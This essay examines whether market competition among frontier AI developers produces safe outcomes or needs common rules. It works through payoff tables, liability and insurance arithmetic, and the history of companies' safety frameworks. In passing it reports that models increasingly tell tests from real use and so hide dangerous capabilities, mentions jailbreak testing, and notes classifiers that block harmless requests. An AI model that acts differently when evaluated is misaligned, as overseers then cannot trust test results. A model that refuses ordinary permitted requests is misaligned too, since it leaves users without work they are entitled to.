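# Can Competition Alone Produce Good Outcomes in AI Development, or Does It Need Common Rules?

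## The question and the terms it needs

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX in the United States, and Alibaba in China. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power. The question is whether this competition alone leads to safe and beneficial AI systems or whether it needs common rules. Common rules are limits or duties that bind every developer, so that none falls behind its rivals by obeying them. Good results might arise bottom-up, from the separate choices of companies, customers, workers and investors. Or they might require top-down measures that developers agree on together or a government imposes on all of them.

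The question drew wide attention in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

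### When competition serves the public

Competition lowers prices because a seller that charges far more than its costs loses buyers to one that charges less. Sellers would all earn more if they agreed to keep prices high, but antitrust law forbids such agreements. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the price war as a case in which companies fail to cooperate and customers gain. Competition also raises quality because buyers move to the better product. It speeds discovery because rivals try different methods, so nobody has to know beforehand which will work. Patent races increase innovation on the whole, although the racers duplicate one another's efforts.

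Safety can improve in the same way. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous refuse it or pay less for it, and the seller also risks lawsuits, new regulation and damage to its reputation. Askell and colleagues note that in a well-functioning market where everyone has perfect information about expected harm, companies should invest as much in safety as is best for society. That result depends on buyers being able to judge the product and sellers bearing the harm it causes.

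AI meets the first condition only in part. A firm that buys an AI model can find out within days whether it writes working code, but a trial that short won't reveal a rare and dangerous failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, reports that developers often don't disclose what data they trained on, what safety problems arose along the way or how the model did on internal tests. They also run internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even developers can miss a dangerous capability before release. Buyers of ordinary products learn from other people's accidents, but that is a poor way to learn about failures that nobody can reverse.

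The second condition fails for very large harms. A court cannot make a company pay more than it has, which Friedman (2025) calls the judgment-proof problem in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company able to pay $1 trillion would cover one sixteenth of a loss that size, and the victims would bear the rest. Once the damage exceeds what it can pay, the company has no financial reason to keep the damage from growing.

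For many everyday faults, though, both conditions hold well enough. Wrong answers, outages and leaked files hurt paying customers, who notice and can leave. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies do not cut safety without limit, given how much they gain from reaching the market early. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together have made drug makers bear more of the cost of failure. Fast competition and safe products can evidently coexist, but this example comes from an industry with strong rules.

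### Externalities and shared hazards

An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose the action. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A brake failure could have hurt pedestrians, who, unlike the owners, had not chosen the car and had no way to reward a safer manufacturer.

Bengio and colleagues apply this idea to AI under the heading of market failures. Many of the harms fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a real person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace to a source. Competition adds to the problem because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market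 share to a less cautious one. Liability law might correct this, but responsibility for a single harm can be divided among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user. Contract, tort and criminal law already apply to AI companies, and some experts expect liability to give victims basic protection, but Bengio and colleagues leave open how well existing law will work.

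Benefits can be external as well. Friedman points out that once a company releases a tool for alignment (making AI systems act as their makers intend), rivals can easily copy it. The company that paid to develop it therefore captures little of its value, and competing firms will produce too few such tools.

The pressure that competition puts on safety depends on the first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in market share or capability from arriving first. When this advantage is large, a developer that cuts testing lowers the expected ranking of all the others, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. This is called a race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues describe a first-mover advantage in AI as an assumption. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in some markets they do better than the pioneer. If that is also true in AI, speed matters less and the pressure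 on safety is weaker.

A shared hazard is a risk of disaster that harms all developers, whichever of them causes it. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both competing firms, including the one that was behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats loss of control over a very advanced AI system as a threat to both the developer and its rival. Unlike a pure externality, a shared hazard gives the developer a selfish reason to avoid it, but that reason may be too weak. If a disaster would do 10 units of damage to each of two developers and 980 to everyone else combined, a developer that counts only its own loss considers 1 percent of the damage.

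### Two payoff tables

Whether fear of a shared hazard restrains developers depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, shows these rankings in payoff tables. In the example here, two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

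| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Either way, A gets one point more by going fast, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been careful. Trust does not help, because a developer who is certain that its rival will be careful still gets more by going fast.

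In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, being fast against a careful rival no longer pays:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. On average, A gets 3*p* by being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, by going fast, so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. Different numbers in the same order could change this threshold but not the type of game.

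Much of the dispute over AI competition is about which payoff table fits. Friedman describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no company can trust its rivals not to exploit its caution, so each presses on even if all would prefer to slow down. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma between states that could race to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain). They then lower the payoff for racing alone, because a lead may not give lasting dominance, and the payoff when both race, because that raises the risk of catastrophe. In the revised table, a state whose rival holds back does equally well by racing or holding back, so the danger has to be slightly worse than their numbers imply before holding back is clearly the better response. Katzke and Futerman (2024)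 had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race between states to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reduces the disagreement to one comparison. If the rival holds back, a developer that builds alone either wins or causes a disaster. Building alone stops being attractive once the probability of disaster times the loss exceeds the probability of winning times the prize. The switch to an assurance game comes at a 50 percent probability of disaster if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and at 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad.

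Developers can differ in these judgments. Suppose A fears disaster enough to have the payoffs of the assurance game, while B is more optimistic and has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B goes fast whatever A does, and A, knowing this, goes fast too. Which game fits may also change with circumstances. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the pressure to race is greatest when the rivals are nearly level. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses both games, the prisoner's dilemma for capability races and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices.

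Both tables leave out the effects on the public. A price war is a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, and their customers are better off because the sellers cannot escape it. In another game, called Deadlock, both developers prefer racing together to being careful together. The round-by-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have this form only if one leaves out the risk that builds up over the race. Developers in a Deadlock do not want a common rule, but the public might still need one if the harm from racing falls mostly on outsiders.

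### Restraint, agreement and law

A developer practises unilateral restraint when it takes a precaution whatever its rivals do. In both tables, a developer that is careful against a fast rival loses one point. Any gains come from effects the tables leave out, for instance when customers or recruits prefer the careful company and its rivals copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this process a race to the top.

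In a voluntary agreement, developers promise one another to be careful. In an earlier statement, OpenAI explained that such cooperation means taking appropriate safety precautions, not ceasing to compete. A promise can raise each developer's estimate of *p*, and in the assurance game that may be all they need, if each can see that the others are keeping their promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer still does better by breaking its promise.

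Binding law changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, going fast is worth exactly one point more than being careful, so a penalty of more than one point makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. The same penalty also works in the assurance game, or stag hunt. This fits Askell and colleagues' general remark that whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma will solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

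Actual proposals mix the three. In September, Amodei proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that begins with a step Anthropic committed to alone, continues with coordination among companies in democratic countries, parts of which would need government support, and ends with coordination between governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was ahead in the race when he made the proposal. Most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and report that a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of these practices by law.

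### Kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

Rules also differ in how much of the decision they take out of a developer's hands. In rising order of force, the main kinds are:

1. General law. Contract, criminal and tort law apply to AI developers as to any other business. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, works mainly through the fear of an expensive judgment. An article in Lawfare gives it an important but "subsidiary" role in governing frontier AI.
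2. Disclosure. Developers must publish their safety plans and test results or report accidents, and they remain free to decide what to build and sell. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes transparency laws as worth having but not enough.
3. Outside audit. People independent of the developer check its claims and practices. In the most intrusive form, an embedded evaluator works inside the company with continuing, employee-like access, somewhat as supervisors do in some banks.
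4. Approval before release. A developer may not put a model on the market until a regulator or another authorised body agrees. The company has to show that the model is safe enough, but it can still build and use the model internally unless the rule covers that too.
5. A limit on speed. The rule applies to development itself, including work that never reaches a customer. Amodei proposes limits of this kind to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.
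6. A treaty. Governments bind one another, and through their own laws the developers in each country. Only an arrangement between states can deal with companies that move abroad to avoid strict rules. The contents could range from shared reporting of accidents to a moratorium.

The list is ordered by how far each rule reaches, and a rule higher on the list may work less well in practice than one below it. A treaty without inspection could restrain developers less than a well-run audit. The stronger rules also depend on the weaker ones for information. A regulator cannot enforce a speed limit without knowing how capable a developer's internal models are, which it learns through disclosure and audit.

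## The case for competition under ordinary law

Some people think general law, the weakest kind of rule, is enough. On this view, governments should enforce contract, tort and criminal law against AI developers, keep the market open to new companies, and otherwise let developers build what they like as fast as they can. Its best-known defenders are the economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies.

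Supporters of competition under ordinary law argue that no central authority knows the right balance between speed, usefulness and caution, and that competing companies discover it by trying different ones. In their view, buyers punish companies that sell unreliable products, having many developers keeps any one of them from abusing its position, and courts make the wrongdoer pay when somebody gets hurt anyway.

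### Knowledge that no regulator has

The claim about central authority comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* explains that Hayek distinguished two kinds of knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). People can state scientific knowledge in general rules and gather it in one place. Knowledge of particular circumstances stays with the people on the spot, such as a shipper who knows a certain steamer will sail half empty. Prices let others act on such knowledge without having it. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without learning why. Acemoglu (2023) quotes Hayek's conclusion that society must solve its economic problem through "some form of decentralization", and adds that for decades people used Hayek's arguments to reject regulation of all kinds.

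Some of the knowledge needed to set safety standards for AI is local. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records can tolerate slow answers but not invented ones, while a game studio may prefer the reverse. A regulator that sets one standard for both will set the wrong one for at least one of them. The technology also changes quickly. Polyakova, in *How — and who — should govern AI?*, argues that legislators cannot foresee what AI will be able to do, and that the European Union's AI Act fell behind within two years. She thinks governance may come bottom-up, from the constraints that developers build into their models. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, goes furthest, calling the market a "discovery machine" and claiming that the center "knows nothing".

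This argument is strong against a planner who chooses products and prices, but weaker against a duty to report accidents or a ban on one dangerous practice, because such rules take much less local knowledge to write. Hayek himself, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours as compatible with competition. He also gave factory smoke as an example of a harm that prices don't reflect.

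Cowen also trusts prices as a guide to the risk of catastrophe. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make forecasts an investor could use. Yglesias answers that the investment advice he has received from such people was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and paid off well. Someone can expect AI companies to become very valuable and also expect a disaster later. Markets are also poorly suited to pricing the worst disasters, because an investor who bets correctly on the collapse of civilisation has no way to collect.

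### Crime, defence and the cost of delay

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applies the argument to misuse. Breaking into a government computer, robbing a bank and making a biological weapon are already crimes, and he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is legal. If someone finds one, the government can ban it. He also wants governments and companies to use AI for defence, for example to protect computer networks and verify that a video is genuine. He thinks large companies, startups and open-source projects should all be free to build, with no protection from one another. He argues that even startups that fail push the large companies to do better.

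On this view, delay mostly hurts the public. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its value and everyone else gets the rest. If that holds for AI, a delay that costs developers $1 billion costs other people $49 billion. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum post, adds that only short-term effects can be predicted reliably, so society should be very reluctant to accept large, concrete losses now for speculative gains in the far future. However, Nordhaus's figure is an average over past innovations and concerns only their benefits, so it can't be used to estimate how large the harms of AI might be.

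*AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (New Savanna, 2026) describes a keynote in which Cowen expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2 percent a year to about 2.5, because of human bottlenecks. Over 20 years, that would make the economy about 10 percent larger. He also calls AI the "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. At these growth rates, delaying the gains by one year would leave output about half a percent lower in each later year. That is a lot of money, but a rule that prevented a large enough disaster could be worth the cost.

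Cowen also doubts that governments could develop AI themselves. His case against nationalisation, as summarised in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), is that private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software. Cowen's original article, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), warns that America's enemies will not slow down if America does. Horowitz thinks regulation is fundamentally misguided. In *Ben Horowitz*, a podcast discussion of whether anyone can or should pause AI (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026), he recalled warning a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating math. But governments already regulate some uses of math, such as how insurers calculate premiums.

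The view has had support in the White House. David Sacks, its adviser on AI at the time, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they should restrain. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump turned down Amodei's proposal for a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

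Andreessen's argument from criminal law covers people who mean to do harm. He dismissed the idea that an AI system might set out to kill people as a category error, arguing that people own and control these systems. Amodei argues that the companies building AI are not fully in control, citing the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Alberto, who reports this argument, leaves open whether such hacks resulted from uncontrollable technology or negligence. The difference matters considerably in law because criminal law rarely applies to harm that nobody intended, so the victims must rely on tort.

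The newsletter Faster, Please! favours continued progress in AI. It doubts that the government will do much to delay that progress and does not expect profit-seeking companies to slow down on their own.

### Competing advisers with different biases

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied a mathematical version of the claim that developers keep one another in check. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, they asked whether a person can get good advice from several AI providers when none of them shares her goals.

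Collina and colleagues describe a game in which a user must choose an action without fully knowing the facts that determine which is best for her. Each AI provider has its own preferences about what she does. The providers first commit to rules for how their models will converse, much as a company fixes a model before releasing it. The user knows these rules, questions the models however she likes, and then does what looks best for her. Collina and colleagues study the game's Nash equilibria, in which no provider could gain by changing only its own rule.

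Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' preferences comes close to the user's. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) be provider *i*'s payoff. There must be weights *wᵢ*, none negative and summing to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the facts

|Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

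The user's preferences lie near the convex hull of the providers' preferences, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The number ε measures the distance from the user's preferences to the closest of these averages.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults medical models that favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose there are two drugs and two models, and each model's objective is the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the two objectives is the patient's benefit plus 0.1 whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the bonus doesn't affect the choice between them. The biases therefore cancel, and ε is zero.

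Under the theorem, the user's expected outcome in every equilibrium is at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. The theorem also requires that the outcome be the same whichever single provider switched to the perfectly aligned model's rule. This condition holds whenever an honest model can tell the user enough to find her best action, because she will then take it no matter which provider's model told her.

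To see why, suppose one of the drug companies switches to the honest rule. In equilibrium no company gains by switching, and the outcome is the same whichever one switches, so the companies' average payoff cannot rise. That average is the doctor's payoff plus a constant, so she is already doing as well as she would with an honest adviser.

Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who chooses imperfectly and for one who tests all the models and then signs up with the best. They also tested whether the condition is realistic. One prompt stood in for a human judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, and 100 rewordings of it stood in for imperfectly aligned AI systems. The best weighted combination of the rewordings matched the "human" substantially better than any single rewording. They found the same pattern in film ratings and opinion polls.

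Biases cancel only when they pull in different directions. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. Both sponsors would rather sell a drug than not, so no weighting of the two models can bring ε below 0.05, and the theorem only guarantees the doctor a result within 0.1 of the ideal. The same problem would arise if every provider profited from keeping users online longer. The user must also know how each model will behave, which is hard when models can distinguish a test from real use.

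The bigger omission is third parties. Only the user and the providers have preferences in this model, so a loss to anyone else counts only if one of them cares about it. A user planning a fraud benefits from competition just as the doctor does, and a single provider that shares the fraudster's aims is enough to satisfy the condition on preferences. The theorem therefore supports the claim that competition protects customers, but third parties still have to rely on the courts.

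### What a court can collect

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and each year runs a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. A safeguard costing $3 billion a year would halve the chance, reducing expected harm by $5 billion a year and leaving society with a net gain of $2 billion a year.

The developer, however, cannot lose more than the $100 billion it has. Its expected loss is $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $0.5 billion with it. The safeguard would cost the developer $3 billion and save it $0.5 billion, so it does not buy the safeguard. Damage to its reputation does not change this, because a company that is already bankrupt has no business left to lose. If victims could prove who caused the harm only half the time, the safeguard would save the developer only $0.25 billion.

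For smaller harms, liability leads developers to pay for safeguards, as its defenders expect. If the same developer faced a 10 percent chance of causing $80 billion of harm, halving that chance would cut its expected liability by $4 billion a year, so it would buy the $3 billion safeguard without a regulator requiring it.

The frequency of the larger case is uncertain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming practical precautions, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 5 percent for every kind, or more than about 1 percent a year. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a lower threshold than $1 trillion. The estimates cover AI as a whole rather than one company, and they are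 opinions, since nobody has observed such events often enough to count them. The same experts ranked competitive racing among the five most severe risks and judged users and the public to be the most exposed.

### Insurance, shared liability and punitive damages

One reply is to make developers insure themselves, as drivers must. If the developer had to insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be about $10 billion a year without the safeguard and $5 billion with it. The developer would then save $5 billion by spending $3 billion. Partial cover may not be enough:

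| Amount available to pay for harm | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $3 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (developer's own assets) | $0.5 billion | No |
| $300 billion (with $200 billion of insurance) | $1.5 billion | No |
| $600 billion (with $500 billion of insurance) | $3 billion | Break-even |
| $1 trillion (with $900 billion of insurance) | $5 billion | Yes |

Insurers must be willing to sell that insurance, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. An insurer's assets are also limited, and it has no past claims from which to price a disaster that has never happened. If it cannot tell which developers have installed the safeguard, it has to charge them all the same premium, which removes the incentive to install it.

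Developers could instead share one another's losses through a mutual insurer, a company owned by its customers. American nuclear operators do something similar under the Price-Anderson Act, which requires them all to contribute after a sufficiently costly accident at any reactor. Under Friedman's shared residual liability, other frontier developers would likewise have to cover what the responsible one cannot pay.

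Suppose seven developers with $100 billion each agree to this. One member's safeguard now saves the group $3.5 billion a year, which is more than it costs, but that member still gets only $0.5 billion of the savings. The mutual therefore has to require the safeguard or charge careless members more. Its members understand the technology, so they may be better at this than an outside insurer. But a disaster that ruined all of them at once would leave nobody to pay, and antitrust law may limit the terms that rivals can impose on each other. A careless developer also has a strong reason to stay out unless the law makes it join, and a law requiring developers to join, or to insure at all, is itself a common rule.

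Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, cannot help after a $1 trillion disaster, because the developer would be bankrupt. They could help after smaller accidents that reveal the same weakness. Suppose the developer also has a 10 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion accident, and the safeguard halves that chance too. The safeguard would be worth buying only if each such accident cost the developer about $50 billion, or 50 times the harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Some disasters may also happen without a smaller accident first.

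### Why a tax on expected harm is hard to set

A government could also charge developers for risk before anything goes wrong, through a Pigouvian tax, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause to others. A tax of $10 billion a year, falling to $5 billion for a developer with the safeguard, would make the safeguard worth buying. But *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax that underestimates the harm charges developers for only part of it.

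Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator needs to know more than the size of the harm. Their model has one developer, many households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI product to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. The test may reveal how harmful the product is, and in the second period the developer decides whether to sell it widely or withdraw it. Each additional user imposes a harm on every household, but the developer counts at most its own share of that harm, so without regulation it releases the product too widely.

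If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, making the developer pay for actual damage completely solves the problem. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers tend to be more optimistic than regulators. Suppose a release would earn $10 billion, and the regulator sees a 2 percent chance of $1 trillion in harm while the developer sees 0.5 percent. Even a developer that could pay the full $1 trillion would expect to pay only $5 billion in damages and would release the product, although the regulator puts the expected harm at $20 billion.

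A tax based on the regulator's own estimate would stop that release, but the size of the trial is harder to control. An optimistic developer expects good news from the trial, so it values the trial more and wants to expose more people than the regulator thinks right. The more optimistic the developer, the higher the tax needed to keep the trial to the right size. The regulator cannot observe this optimism, and a developer asked about it will claim to be pessimistic in order to pay less. With a single rate for everyone, the regulator can get the trial size right only on average.

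Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should limit the trial's size directly, then use the results to decide whether to approve wider release. In their model, every developer wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does, so one limit works for all of them and the regulator doesn't need to know their beliefs. The result also holds when developers have limited assets. In an earlier version of the paper, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023) found that neither approval nor testing was enough on its own, and recommended combining mandatory testing with liability.

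The case for approval depends on assumptions that a defender of markets would dispute. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too fearful, blocking good products would count as a success. Their model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the effects of competition, good or bad. And they accept that liability for actual damage works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce payment. Developers probably do know more about everyday faults, but they may be guessing as much as the regulator about a disaster that has never happened.

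## The case for making safety something companies compete on

In Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", recruits and customers reward careful developers, and rivals copy them without orders from a judge or regulator. The rewards come before anyone gets hurt, whereas courts deal with careless developers afterward.

### How one company could pull up the rest

Amodei describes several ways one company can lead others to adopt safer practices. It can publish a safety technique for others to use. Responsible practices attract talented staff, so companies that compete for the same recruits have a reason to match them. Customers and the press sometimes reward good practice as well. His main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he writes that many joined because of a particular practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they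 chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

He compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, through which people pursuing their own interests serve the public without meaning to. He thinks people underestimate the process because nobody directs it. The comparison fits only in part. Smith's market works even if the baker cares only about money and the customer only about bread. A race to the top can also work with selfish companies, but only if recruits, customers or journalists care about safety and can see which companies provide it.

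How much recruits and customers have to care about a safety practice depends on how much a developer gives up by adopting it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gains one point by going fast, whatever its rival does. Suppose that when one developer is careful and the other fast, recruits and customers worth *r* points move from the fast one to the careful one. Against a careful rival, going fast now earns 4 − *r* points and being careful earns 3. Against a fast rival, going fast earns 2 and being careful earns 1 + *r*. Being careful is better in both cases when *r* is above 1. Rivals should therefore copy a practice if they would give up less than the recruits and customers at stake are worth, and ignore it if they would give up more. Publishing a policy document takes little effort, but holding back a new model for months could lose a company a large part of its lead.

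### Techniques, recruits and customers

Safety techniques spread easily because copying them takes much less work than inventing them. Anthropic (2026) reports that some companies now use classifiers similar to its own, which are filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Companies can also learn from each other directly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in August 2025 the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found Anthropic's Claude 4 models less good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards.

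However, as Friedman noted of alignment tools, easy copying also leaves companies with little commercial reason to pay for new ones.

The evidence about recruits comes mostly from Amodei himself, and a rival that shows interest in a practice may not adopt it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic. The companies they turn down would then get a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

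Employees can also exert pressure by leaving. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the resignation as part of the pressure on lawmakers to act. In that case the researcher exerted influence through politics rather than competition for staff.

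Customers reward reliability because they notice everyday faults, but they gain little by rewarding protection against catastrophe. If a bank switches to the developer with the best safeguards against biological weapons, the bank is hardly any safer, because an attacker can still use the model it stopped using.

Some customers push against safeguards, because they notice when a filter blocks a harmless request but don't see the attacks it prevents. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that to run Anthropic's classifiers, staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide on requests for exemptions.

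Opinion polls suggest that the public cares about AI safety. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly. But these are opinions about government policy, and they don't show how many people would pay more for a careful developer's model or accept a less capable one.

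### How safety frameworks spread and changed

The best-documented case of copying is the safety framework, a document in which a developer states which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version from the 12 companies that have published one. Their first versions appeared on these dates:

| First version | Company |
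|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| June 17, 2024 | Naver |
| July 2, 2024 | Magic |
| February 3–17, 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Nvidia |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind released their frameworks three and eight months after Anthropic released its own, and Anthropic counts both as a success for the race to the top. They are the strongest examples because no law required them, but Anthropic's influence may not have been the only cause. In 2023, Karnofsky had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop such policies and pitch them to developers.

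The later frameworks are weaker evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recounts that 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. About nine months later, seven companies did so within 15 days of each other, which looks more like keeping a promise to governments than competing for recruits. Some signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had still published nothing when METR compiled its index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a framework, so a new framework no longer shows that voluntary copying works.

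A race to the top should also make the frameworks stronger over time. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. The companies added 173 new commitments, but of their 306 material changes to existing ones, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating", such as doubling from its earlier rate. It deleted the doubling example while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

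When companies published an account of their changes, they failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the commitments they had weakened, compared with 52 percent of those they had strengthened. Recruits and journalists can't punish a company for weakening a commitment if they don't notice the change.

These figures have limits. Language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. The count also gives a minor edit the same weight as the loss of a major promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that a company may change its public commitments without changing what it does, or may have learned that the original commitments were badly calibrated.

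### Why Anthropic revised its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter safeguards to specified levels of capability. The company committed to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, published on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that some of the strongest measures, such as protecting models from theft by governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had.

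Anthropic did give its rivals' conduct as a reason. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

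Karnofsky, who led the revision, says the main reason for it was design flaws in the old policy. Some of the policy's future security goals were so demanding that he saw no way to reach them in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. As Williams and Freund point out, this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The thresholds were also hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a laboratory trial didn't settle whether it was high.

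Karnofsky also says he never meant such policies to make responsible companies slow down alone, and earlier versions of Anthropic's policy let it relax its safeguards if rivals did not have similar ones. But the two explanations overlap, because he accepts that a long slowdown might have been a good idea if the other developers could be relied on to do the same.

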